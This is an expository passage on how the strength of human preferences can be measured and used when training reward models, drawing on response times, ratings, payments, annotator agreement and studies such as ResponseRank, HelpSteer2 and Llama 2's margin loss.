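Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can reveal a preference even when the distribution of the noise is unknown. They assume only that a choice is faster when the difference in value is larger at that moment. Suppose someone chooses between x and y many times. If, for every time limit t, at least half of the choices made within t seconds were for x, then the person's average utility for x is at least as high as for y.

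This condition prevents the mistake in the example with the changing attitude to risk. The certain payment is chosen 60% of the time overall, but the fastest choices are all for the gamble, because only the gamble is ever better by a wide margin. Neither option leads at every deadline, so an analyst using this test would draw no conclusion. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the test always identifies the right option if the noise is symmetric, or if choices follow a drift-diffusion model with constant or narrowing thresholds.

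If noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. One suitable measure, used by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, is the time by which half of all trials have ended in a choice of the preferred option. The average response time is not suitable. If Ruth chose B over C in 90 of 100 trials, the measure would be the time of her 50th fastest choice of B. Suppose this is 3 seconds, and the corresponding time for A over C is 2 seconds. Her preference for A over C is then stronger than her preference for B over C, so she prefers A to B, although she never compared them.

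Response times used this way rank preference strengths but don't give their ratios, because the method doesn't assume how quickly response time falls as strength rises. Under the stronger assumption of Fechnerian noise, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues derive a formula that predicts exact choice probabilities for new pairs. All these results require the same person to choose between the same pair of options many times, which text annotators rarely do.

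### Ratings and payments

A simpler approach is to ask people how strong their preferences are, usually with a rating. But Whitfill and Slocum point out that a rating of 5 out of 5 doesn't mean the preference is five times as strong as one with a rating of 1. Annotators may also use the same scale differently. One might give the top rating to any clear improvement, while another saves it for dangerous errors.

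Whitfill and Slocum prefer to measure preference strength in money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They collected judgments on more than 25,000 pairs of replies, with five annotators saying how much of a fixed budget they would pay for the better reply. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than simply choosing the better one. One high value, 6.34, was for a question about data structures, where one reply was a full answer and the other was an error code. One low value, 0.13, was for a question about the nuclear family, where both replies were accurate but one was more formal and informative. Annotators can evidently distinguish a failed answer from a plain one, but two examples can't show whether the improvement in the first pair is fifty times as important as the improvement in the second.

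The annotators never paid the amounts they named, as Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge, so an exaggerated or careless answer had no consequences for them. Wealth also distorts the amounts. If Omar is much richer than Ruth, he might offer more than she would for an improvement that matters less to him. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation. This corrects for wealth and for a habit of naming large sums, but it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally spread out. An annotator who received many medical questions would have a large standard deviation, so the division would shrink her values for dangerous errors.

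Whitfill and Slocum also report that the payments are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution would be, which they count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in repeated judgments of one pair, not for how strengths vary from one pair to another.

### When prices, ratings and strength judgments disagree

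If ratings, payments and judgments of strength all measured the same thing, they would at least put options in the same order. Mellers and colleagues tested this with 48 students and 36 gambles, each with a prize between $3 and $56.70 and a chance of winning between 5% and 94%. The students rated how attractive each gamble was and named the most they would pay to play it and the least they would accept to sell it. They also chose between pairs of gambles and rated the strength of each preference from 0 to 80.

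The gambles included 55 pairs with roughly equal average winnings, such as a 94% chance of $3 and a 5% chance of $56.70. The table shows how often the gamble with the better chance of winning ranked higher, using the median answers:

| Task | Share of pairs in which the likelier win ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Selling price | 2% |
| Buying price | 25% |
| Strength of preference | 60% |
| Attractiveness rating | 89% |

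For most of these pairs, a researcher could therefore get either order by choosing which question to ask. In a second experiment, 24 students knew that they would play their higher-ranked gambles for money, so they had a reason to be consistent in every task, but their answers conflicted about as often as in the first experiment.

Mellers and colleagues think people value prizes and chances the same way in all the tasks but combine those values differently. People seem to add the two values when they rate attractiveness and multiply them when they set a price. If so, the disagreement between ratings and prices might be smaller for options that involve no chance, such as two replies from a language model. But annotators still have to weigh accuracy against style, and could do so differently for a rating than for a payment.

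The strength judgments also had an internal problem. For three gambles with nearly equal average winnings, the median strengths were:

- 10 for a 52% chance of $3 over a 5% chance of $31.50
- 22 for a 5% chance of $31.50 over a 9% chance of $17.50
- 12 for a 52% chance of $3 over a 9% chance of $17.50

If the ratings measured differences on one scale, the last rating would be 32. People may use the numbers from 0 to 80 unevenly, but the last difference should still get a higher rating than either of its parts, and it got only 12. Among 400 sets of three gambles, 32% of the median judgments failed this weaker requirement, as did 36% in the experiment with real payments. The failures tended to occur when two of the gambles had similar prizes or similar chances. The similarity may make the remaining difference stand out, as it does with the extra dollar for Rome.

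### Agreement among annotators

When several annotators judge the same pair, the analyst can treat their agreement as a sign of preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement this way for language models but warn that such signals are noisy. A 3–1 split, for example, could mean that all four annotators have the same weak preference for reply x and each would choose it 75% of the time. It could also mean that three quarters of people firmly prefer x and the rest firmly prefer the other reply, because they want different things from an answer.

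Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish a shared weak preference from a firm division. If they all have the weak preference, about 38% will give a different answer the second time, whereas none will if they are firmly divided. The distinction matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know how much users would lose by getting the other reply, but not to one who only wants to predict what share of users will choose x.

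Results from small panels also depend heavily on chance. Four annotators who each have a 75% chance of choosing x will all choose it 32% of the time and split 3–1 in its favour 42% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, those figures become 81% and 17%. One panel's result is therefore compatible with very different strengths. Larger panels would reduce this problem, but annotators would still agree almost unanimously about spelling slips.

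### Comparing strengths between people

Suppose a travel company has to choose one excursion for a group in which some members want a boat trip and others want to visit a museum. Even if the company knows how strongly each person prefers one excursion to the other on that person's own scale, it can't meaningfully add these strengths together, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of one member's numbers by ten wouldn't change that member's own choices, but it could change the group's total enough to reverse the decision.

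The company therefore needs another assumption to put people on the same scale. It could set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but then someone who barely cares counts as much as someone who cares intensely. It could count a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which gives wealthy people more influence. Or it could treat equally consistent choices as signs of equally strong preferences, in which case the annotator with a threshold of 2 counts twice as much as her less cautious colleague. Records of choices don't show which of these assumptions is right.

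### Distortion

Even with a common scale, comparisons may not show which option is best on average. Suppose six of ten people value the boat at 0.3 and the museum at 0, while the other four value the museum at 1 and the boat at 0. The boat wins a vote six to four, but its average utility is 0.18, less than half the museum's 0.4.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how large such losses can be for language models. It assumes that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any available choice could give, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population that makes this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest average utility available. In the excursion example, the ratio is 0.4/0.18, or about 2.2.

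The users choose by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two options' scores is their utility difference multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more consistent choices. Choice frequencies would be enough to find a single person's best option, but with many people the developer sees only the average of their choice probabilities. This average depends on more than the average strength of their preferences, because the logistic function that turns score differences into probabilities isn't a straight line.

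In the excursion example, the average strength of preference for the museum over the boat is 0.22. If β is 10, a single person with that preference would choose the museum 90% of the time. The group, however, chooses the museum in only 43% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to the group's choices would therefore give the boat the higher score.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

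(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. The minimum rises with β because more consistent choices reveal less about strength.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can have a distortion of nearly β when β is large, about twice the minimum. If the trained model must also stay close to the original one, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the developer samples the replies for comparison in a correlated way. *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method for finding a mix of replies that no other mix beats in comparisons, keeps the distortion close to the minimum in all these settings. These figures are for the worst possible population. If the people who prefer the boat feel about as strongly as those who prefer the museum, an ordinary reward model may choose well.

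### Predicting choices between gambles

A scale of preference strength would be more useful for decisions under uncertainty if it also predicted choices between gambles. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used data from two experiments, in which people faced the same pairs of gambles several times, to compare ways of predicting these choices. They fitted standard utility functions to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The best of these functions predicted 60% of the other choices correctly in one experiment and 59% in the other, where guessing would get about 50%. The method based on response times predicted 76% and 72% correctly.

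These results support response times as a signal of strength, but they don't show that strengths can serve as gamble utilities. The response-time method ranks two gambles by how quickly people choose each of them over a reference gamble, or the reference gamble over them. It doesn't estimate what a prize is worth or average over prizes. The utility functions, which assign a value to each prize, predicted poorly, perhaps because the assumed curves or noise were wrong. When Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed Fechnerian noise and predicted choice frequencies instead of single choices, the response-time method lost its advantage.

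Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test on language models in *Utility Engineering*. They fitted Thurstone's model to each language model's choices between outcomes and used its choices about lotteries to place the lotteries on the same scale. They then compared each lottery's position with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' positions. On Ines's strength scale, for example, an even chance of A or C lies at 0.28 instead of at the average, 0.5, a gap of 0.22. The average gap was smaller for larger models, and the trend was similar when the models had to infer the probabilities from a description.

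Larger models may come closer to expected utility, but part of the trend could come from more accurate measurement. *How AI Systems Think About Education* quotes another finding by Mazeika and colleagues, that fitted utilities explain larger models' choices more accurately. If a model's choices don't fit any scale well, the estimated positions of its outcomes and lotteries will contain errors. These errors would produce gaps between a lottery's estimated position and the average for its outcomes, even if the model gave every lottery exactly the average value of its outcomes.

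## Why strength helps to predict new comparisons

Suppose a travel company knows that Ruth prefers A to B and A to C, but has never asked her to choose between B and C. Those two choices don't tell the company which of the two she would pick. If it also knows that she prefers A to C more strongly than A to B, it can work out that she prefers B to C. Kaufmann and colleagues use an example like this to explain why preference strength should help a model to predict comparisons that nobody has made. If strengths are differences between scores on one scale, then

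(s(A) − s(C)) − (s(A) − s(B)) = s(B) − s(C)

so Ruth prefers B to C exactly when the first strength on the left is larger than the second. The company only has to know which strength is larger. If it knows the actual strengths, 1 and 0.3, it can also work out the strength of the unseen preference, 0.7.

### When the order is not enough

The company doesn't always need strengths. If it knows that Ruth prefers A to B and B to C, it can infer by transitivity that she prefers A to C. But if it knows only that she prefers A to both B and C, it can't infer how she ranks B against C. Likewise, if it knows only that she prefers both A and B to C, it can't infer how she ranks A against B. So for two of the three possible missing pairs, the prediction depends on strength.

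Knowing how strong preferences are reduces the number of questions needed by more when there are more options. Suppose the company has ten holidays and asks Ruth to compare one of them with each of the other nine. From her choices alone, it learns only which holidays she likes more than that one and which she likes less. If it can also rank the nine preferences by strength, it can put all ten holidays in order, because a stronger preference means a higher place among the holidays she likes more and a lower place among those she likes less. The company can then work out which holiday she prefers in each of the 45 possible pairs after asking about only nine.

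Without strengths, no method can guarantee a full ranking of ten options in fewer than 22 comparisons, because the options have about 3.6 million possible orders and 21 answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million. When fewer comparisons are enough, the ranking of strengths supplies the rest of the information, so the company saves effort only if strengths take little effort to record.

### Cases where the inference fails

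The inference assumes that a single scale fits all the comparisons, which is impossible if preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox. Suppose a third of the company's customers rank the holidays A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each customer is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the first two results gives odds of 2 to 1 for each, multiplies them to get 4 to 1, and predicts that 80% of customers will choose A over C, when only 33% will.

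Preference strengths may not fit one scale even when the order of preferences is consistent. For example, the three median strengths from Mellers and colleagues' students didn't add up. The strengths from comparing each of the other two gambles with the 9% chance of $17.50 imply that the students would prefer the 5% chance of $31.50 to the 52% chance of $3, but when asked, they preferred the 52% chance.

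The strengths must also be comparable from one pair to the next. Suppose Ruth compares A with C and rates her preference for A 4 out of 10, because she saves higher numbers for things more important than holidays. Omar compares A with B and rates his preference for A 8. If the company pools these ratings, A seems to beat B by more than it beats C, so the company concludes that people prefer C to B, even though Ruth and Omar both prefer B to C. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) adds that a rater's biases may change over time, so even one person's ratings on different days may not be comparable.

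The company can avoid this mistake by comparing strengths only within one person's answers, as Kaufmann and colleagues do with response times. But then it can infer Ruth's preference between B and C only if she has compared both with A.

Response time can also mislead when all the comparisons come from one person, because people choose quickly when a difference is easy to spot, as with a spelling mistake. Suppose an annotator takes one second to choose a good reply over a misspelled copy of it, and eight seconds to choose the same good reply over a very different and much worse one. An analyst who treats speed as a sign of strength would wrongly conclude that the misspelled copy is the worse of the two rejected replies.

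Even an unbiased signal contains random error. Suppose each recorded strength has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, on the scale where A is 1 and C is 0. The company would then get Ruth's preference between B and C wrong 16% of the time and Omar's wrong 39% of the time. Omar's error rate is higher because B and C are closer together for him, which also means a mistake would matter less to him.

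### Options described by features

So far the company could predict preferences only between options that it had already asked about. A learned preference model can go further because it calculates scores from descriptions. Suppose the company describes each holiday by two numbers, the extra dry days it offers and whether it has a sea view (1 if it does and 0 if not), and assumes that

score = w₁ × extra dry days + w₂ × sea view

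Ruth prefers (3, 0), a holiday with three extra dry days, to the basic holiday (0, 0) with a strength of 3. She prefers (0, 1), a holiday with a sea view, to the basic one with a strength of 2. So 3w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, which makes the weights 1 and 2. The model now predicts that she would prefer a sea view to one extra dry day, (0, 1) to (1, 0), with a strength of 1, even though (1, 0) has never appeared in a comparison.

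Ruth's choices alone show only that both weights are positive. Weights of 2 and 1 fit her choices just as well, and with those weights she would prefer the extra dry day. Knowing which of her two preferences is stronger shows only that 3w₁ is greater than w₂, so a sea view is worth less than three dry days but could still be worth more or less than one. Predicting her choice in this example requires either the sizes of the strengths or more comparisons.

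The company could simply ask Ruth whether she would rather have a sea view or an extra dry day. Any question that makes her give up one feature to get another reveals something about the weights, even if she doesn't say how strong her preference is. Comparisons where one option is better in every respect reveal little from her choices alone, but the company can still use them to learn about her trade-offs if she also says how strong her preferences are.

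The prediction also depends on the formula. If the first dry day is worth 2.2 to Ruth and the next two are worth 0.4 each, three dry days are still worth 3 in total, but she now prefers one dry day to a sea view. A neural network can learn this kind of curve, but it needs data on holidays with one and two dry days.

Reward models for language models depend heavily on features. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, note that comparisons can't determine separate scores unless a chain of comparisons connects all the options. Annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt, so no such chain connects replies to different prompts. The reward model has to apply what it learns from one prompt to another through features that their replies share.

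When few comparisons link two groups of options, predictions across the groups are not much better than with no link. Shah and colleagues derive limits on the total squared error for different patterns of comparison. If only one compared pair links two halves of the options, every prediction across the halves depends on that pair. Ignoring constant factors, their limit for 100 options is about 100 times as large in this case as it would be if the same number of comparisons were spread evenly.

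### How much one choice reveals

A Bradley–Terry model can estimate preference strengths just from how often people choose each option, but it needs far more data when preferences are strong. If people choose x over y with probability p, each choice provides p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about the score difference. After n choices, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

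Recording response times changes this calculation. Echenique and colleagues give the joint probability of a choice and its decision time in the drift-diffusion model, where a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold. Their formula implies that, when the threshold is 1, the information about the score difference from a choice recorded with its time equals a quarter of the mean decision time. The last two columns of the table give the number of choices needed for a standard error of 0.5.

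| Score difference | Chance of choosing x | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time | Choices needed without times | Choices needed with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.190 | 38 | 21 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.121 | 226 | 33 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.083 | 1,622 | 48 |

A company without response times can't easily avoid strong preferences by asking only about pairs that are close in value, because it doesn't know in advance which pairs those are. People also take longer to decide between such pairs. With response times, each second of deliberation gives the same amount of information about the drift, whether the preference is weak or strong. Without them, a second spent on a pair with a difference of 6 gives about 1/34 as much information as a second spent on an evenly matched pair.

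These figures assume that people decide exactly as the model describes, and that the analyst knows the threshold and can subtract the time spent reading.

### Learning scores from choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* extends this reasoning to many pairs whose scores depend on shared features. The method divides each pair's average choice by its average decision time, then fits the feature weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

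The method's theoretical guarantee depends on the shortest average decision time in the dataset, so one very easy pair weakens the guarantee for every pair. For weak preferences, the theory doesn't establish whether the method is better than one that uses only choices. In simulations with 50 questions each, decision times added little but did no harm when preferences were weak. As the gaps in value between the simulated options widened, the choice-only method at first found the best option more often, because that option was easier to tell apart from the others. Beyond a certain point the method did worse, because too many of the answers were predictable.

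This method needs an average time for each pair, but most datasets contain only one answer per pair. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, solve this in two stages. They first fit a rough reward model to the choices and use it to estimate the average time for each pair. They then fit the final reward model to both the choices and the recorded times, with a correction that keeps small first-stage errors from affecting it much. Roughly speaking, a 10% error in the first stage changes the result by about 1%.

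Sawarni and colleagues prove that, when scores are weighted sums of features, the choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. The difference arises because choices lose information faster than decision times shrink, as the table above shows. Once a preference is strong, each extra point of score difference divides the information in a choice by almost e (about 2.7), whereas the mean decision time falls only in inverse proportion to the difference. Their result also applies to comparisons that the analyst did not select.

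Echenique and colleagues prove that, for a weighted sum of features, the average squared error in the predicted strengths is at most a constant divided by the number of comparisons. The guarantee holds even if some features hardly vary, because it covers predictions for pairs like those in the data, not the weights. If every holiday the company has compared has a sea view, the company can predict further comparisons between such holidays without knowing how much the view is worth. But the guarantee wouldn't cover the company's first comparison between a holiday with a view and one without.

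Most tests of these methods use simulated answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fits a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then uses it to generate new choices and response times. In these simulations, using response times as well as choices identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone in the same amount of time. It made little difference if the time spent taking in the options wasn't subtracted from the response times. Sawarni and colleagues use a dataset of about 500,000 images generated from text. They use another model's scores in place of people's preferences and simulate both choices and times. Their method had a considerably lower error than one using choices alone. These results show how much response times could help if people behaved as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but they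 don't test whether people behave that way.

### Predicting choices that people actually made

Echenique and colleagues also predicted real choices, using data from an earlier experiment in which people chose between payments at different dates. They fitted a model to 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 more. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average, and the model that used response times predicted better than one trained only on choices. Including response times also increased the estimated weight that people gave to later payments.

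The model also predicted response times, and 95% of the actual times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the times followed a normal distribution with the predicted spread, only about 68% would fall in that range, so the predicted spread was probably too wide, which makes the 95% figure less impressive.

This experiment, like the experiments with gambles that Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used, collected many choices from each person between options with a few numerical features. An annotator who compares two essays has much more to read and may never see a similar pair again, so the gain for reward models could be smaller.

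### Scores against comparisons

Another way to obtain strengths is to have people score each option, then subtract one score from the other. Scores seem to hold more information than comparisons, since anyone can turn scores into an order but not the reverse. Shah and colleagues tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for every item or to pick the item with the higher number from each pair. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Rating taglines and rating search results had no right answers, so for those two tasks the table gives the rate of disagreement between people.

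| Task | Error from comparisons | Error from scores | Median time for comparisons | Median time for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
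| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two things by scoring each one first. In the two tasks that depended on opinion, however, error rates differed by only 2 and 5 percentage points, so the advantage of comparing may be smaller for preferences than for facts.

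Comparisons can also produce more accurate numerical estimates. For three of the tasks with right answers, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people at random from each version and used their answers to estimate the true values. The mean squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, and for spelling mistakes the two methods were almost equal, at 0.358 and 0.350. Comparisons ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks.

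Shah and colleagues prove that the errors of both methods depend in the same way on the number of items and answers. So if comparisons are better at a given level of noise, they stay better as the data grow. But the proven upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so a company can't use the theory to choose between the methods. Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few questions with known answers.

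These experiments are a reason not to replace comparisons with scores, but they aren't a reason to avoid recording strength alongside a choice. An annotator who picks the better reply and then rates how much better it is has still made the comparison. Measuring her response time requires no extra judgment from her.

### Subtracting one strong preference from another

When a model uses two strong preferences to predict a third, a small change in one of them can change the prediction greatly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) analyse this effect in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*. Suppose customers choose A over C 99% of the time, and B over C 99% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that they will choose A over B half the time. If A's figure rises to 99.9%, the prediction rises to 91%. This is because A's lead over C grows from 4.6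 to 6.9 on the model's score scale while B's stays at 4.6, which puts A 2.3 ahead of B.

A company would struggle to notice such a change in its data, because 100 customers could easily all make the same choice in both cases. If the true rate is 99%, there is a 37% chance that none of them will choose C. If it is 99.9%, the chance is 90%.

In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, two models are trained on the same data. One learns a probability of 98.01% for one pair and the other learns 99.99%, while both learn the same probability for a second pair. For an unseen pair, the first model predicts 50%. They report that the second predicts about 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%. They also prove that every model in which choice probability is a smooth, symmetric function of score differences can be arbitrarily sensitive in this way, so replacing the logistic curve with another would not solve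 the problem.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether small changes in preference data also cause large changes in a language model's predictions. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time, while the rate at which the second beat the third varied between datasets from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The data never compared the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the second animal's rate against the third from 0% to 5% should raise the first animal's predicted rate against the third from 0% to 84%. The trained models' predictions did jump after fairly small changes in the data. But some jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli think the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be the reason.

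They see a choice between modelling strong preferences accurately, which makes predictions about other comparisons fragile, and deliberately weakening those preferences to make the model more stable. They suggest that accuracy may matter more for a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and stability more for a general-purpose one. Asking people to rank three or more options at once should also reduce the sensitivity, but such data cost more to collect.

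A separate strength signal would help with part of this problem. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, people who choose A over C 99.9% of the time take about a third less time to decide than those who choose it 99% of the time, so response times could distinguish two cases that look the same in a small sample of choices. But a small proportional error in a large strength can still be larger than the difference between two such strengths. If A and B both lead C by 6, and the signal overstates A's lead by 15%, the model predicts that 71% of customers will choose A over B instead of 50%.

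Comparing A and B directly avoids the subtraction. Based on the figures in the earlier table, 48 timed choices between A and C and another 48 between B and C would estimate the difference between A and B with a standard error of about 0.7. Sixteen untimed choices between A and B would give a standard error of 0.5.

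## What happened when strength was added to reward-model training

A developer who has recorded how strong each preference was still has to use that information when training the reward model. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that is larger the worse the model fits the data. For the Bradley–Terry model, the loss from one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. If d is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one, this is

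loss = ln(1 + e^(−d))

The loss keeps falling as the score difference d grows, so training on a single recorded choice always pushes d higher, whether the rejected reply contained a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the differences stay finite partly because a neural network tends to give similar replies similar scores. Developers have added preference strength to training by changing the loss.

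### Margins, weights and regression

Meta's reward models for Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, had to meet a margin. Their developers subtracted a number m from d, and made m larger when annotators had said that the chosen reply was much better:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−(d − m)))

The weighted loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) leaves d alone and multiplies the whole loss by the stated strength:

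loss = m × ln(1 + e^(−d))

Whitfill and Slocum use regression, which treats the stated strength as the difference the model should predict:

loss = (d − m)²

Suppose d is currently 2. The table shows how strongly training pushes d up for a weak preference and for a strong one, measured by how fast the loss falls as d rises.

| Loss | Weak preference (m = 1) | Strong preference (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
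| Bradley–Terry | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Weighted | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Regression | −2 | 2 |

Only regression lowers d when it exceeds the annotator's rating. A margin or a weight makes training push harder on strong preferences but sets no upper limit on d for weak ones. A weight may not change the fitted d. If the travel company gave all ten choices between A and B the same weight, the best-fitting d would still be 0.85, however large the weight. Weights matter when raising d for one pair lowers it for another, because they then determine which pair training favors.

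All three losses need numbers, so the developer has to decide how large a score difference "much better" represents. Regression depends on those numbers most, because it treats a rating of 3 as three times as strong as a rating of 1.

Sawarni and colleagues apply regression to response times. In the drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1, strength multiplied by average time equals the average choice, counting x as 1 and y as −1. With d now standing for x's score minus y's, the simplest loss is (choice − d × t)², where t is the estimated average time for the pair. But any error in t would then distort d. Their corrected loss is

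loss = (choice − (T − t) × d₀ − d × t)²

where T is the recorded time and d₀ is a rough first estimate of d. When d₀ is close to d, the terms containing t almost cancel, so a poor estimate of t does little harm.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, proposed by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of the strengths. It ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the model to assign that ranking a high probability.

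Suppose Ruth took two seconds to choose A over C and five seconds to choose A over B. If faster choices show stronger preferences, "A over C" comes first in the ranking and "A over B" second. Last comes a virtual element, which isn't a real comparison and has a fixed strength of 0. Writing s₁ for A's score minus C's, and s₂ for A's score minus B's, the probability of this ranking is

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

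This is the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one element at a time from those that remain. The chance of drawing an element is proportional to e raised to its strength.

Now take two sets of scores. In the first, A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 0. The second swaps the scores of B and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ruth's two choices have a probability of 70% with either set, so they give no reason to favour one set over the other. Her ranking has a probability of 62% with the first set and 11% with the second. Training on the ranking therefore favours the first set, which predicts that she prefers B to C, even though she was never asked to compare them.

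The virtual element lets the same loss account for the direction of each preference. Because it comes last in every ranking, the ranking is probable only if every strength is above zero, meaning the chosen option outscores the rejected one. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to e^s / (e^s + 1), the Bradley–Terry probability, so a developer can mix comparisons with and without a strength signal.

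Each ranking covers only comparisons whose signals can be measured against each other, such as response times from the same annotator. Kaufmann and colleagues call each of these groups of comparisons a stratum, and they train one network on all the strata.

### Checking distances separately from order

A model can predict every choice correctly and still get the strengths of the preferences wrong. To measure this, Kaufmann and colleagues define the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation, across random pairs of items, between the absolute difference in the items' true utilities and the absolute difference in the model's scores. A value of 1 means that the model's distances match the true ones except for scale, and 0 means that the two are not linearly related.

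A model that gave Ruth's holidays Omar's numbers, with B at 0.2 instead of 0.7, would predict all her choices correctly. But its distances for the three pairs would be 0.8, 0.2 and 1 instead of the true 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the correlation would be only 0.16. A model that turned her scale upside down, with A at 0, B at 0.3 and C at 1, would get every choice wrong and still have a correlation of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

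It also requires the true utilities, which researchers know only in simulations. For real data, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using the scores of a Bradley–Terry model trained on a much larger dataset instead. But such a model may exaggerate small, obvious improvements, in which case a high correlation with its scores would be a poor sign.

### Simulated response times

Kaufmann and colleagues simulated items with 20 random attributes each and used a random neural network to determine each item's true utility. The models trained on 50 comparisons and predicted the choices in 200 others. To imitate fast and slow annotators, the researchers split the comparisons into five groups and multiplied each group's response times by a random factor. They ran 100 trials, each with new data. The table shows how many choices the models predicted correctly.

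| Simulated choices and times | Bradley–Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61–83% of it. It also learned distances better than Bradley–Terry, raising the distance correlation from 0.53 to 0.67 without noise, from 0.53 to 0.68 with noisy choices and times, and from 0.50 to 0.56 under the drift-diffusion model. The Bradley–Terry correlations are well above zero, so a model can learn something about strength from choices alone.

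The last two columns of the table show the risk. Shuffling the times lowered the score by about nine points compared with ignoring them, at least twice the gain from using unshuffled times. Leaving out the groups lowered it by four to six points. The paper's text describes this version as slightly better than the baseline, but its tables don't support that. In this setting, a developer who is unsure whether a signal tracks strength therefore has more to lose than to gain by using it.

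Kaufmann and colleagues also tried regression, using the exact formula that had produced the response times in the first two simulations. When all groups worked at the same speed and there was no noise, regression predicted 83.2% of choices correctly, compared with 81.5% for ResponseRank. When speeds differed, which is more realistic, regression's accuracy fell to 64.2%. ResponseRank avoids such a large loss by using only the order within groups.

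### Three real signals

The main test with human data used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of replies. Four annotators judged each pair and said whether their preference was clear or slight, and the dataset includes how long they took. Kaufmann and colleagues set 2,000 pairs aside for testing. For training, they drew one of the four judgments for each remaining pair and dropped ties, which left roughly 5,800 comparisons. They started from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and repeated the training 30 times with different splits.

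Their agreement score subtracts the judgments for one reply from those for the other, counting a slight preference as half a judgment, and divides the result by four. If three annotators clearly prefer x and the fourth slightly prefers y, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. They ranked comparisons by this score without forming groups, and each ranking contained between four and five comparisons on average.

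The table gives accuracy on the MultiPref test pairs and the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark with tasks unlike the training data.

| Strength signal | MultiPref test | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None, two passes through the data | 74.2% | 51.1 |
| None, three passes | 70.9% | 52.6 |
| Random order | 72.2% | 47.7 |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2 |
| Clear or slight | 73.9% | 53.2 |
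| Agreement of four annotators | 75.4% (half the data) | 55.6 |

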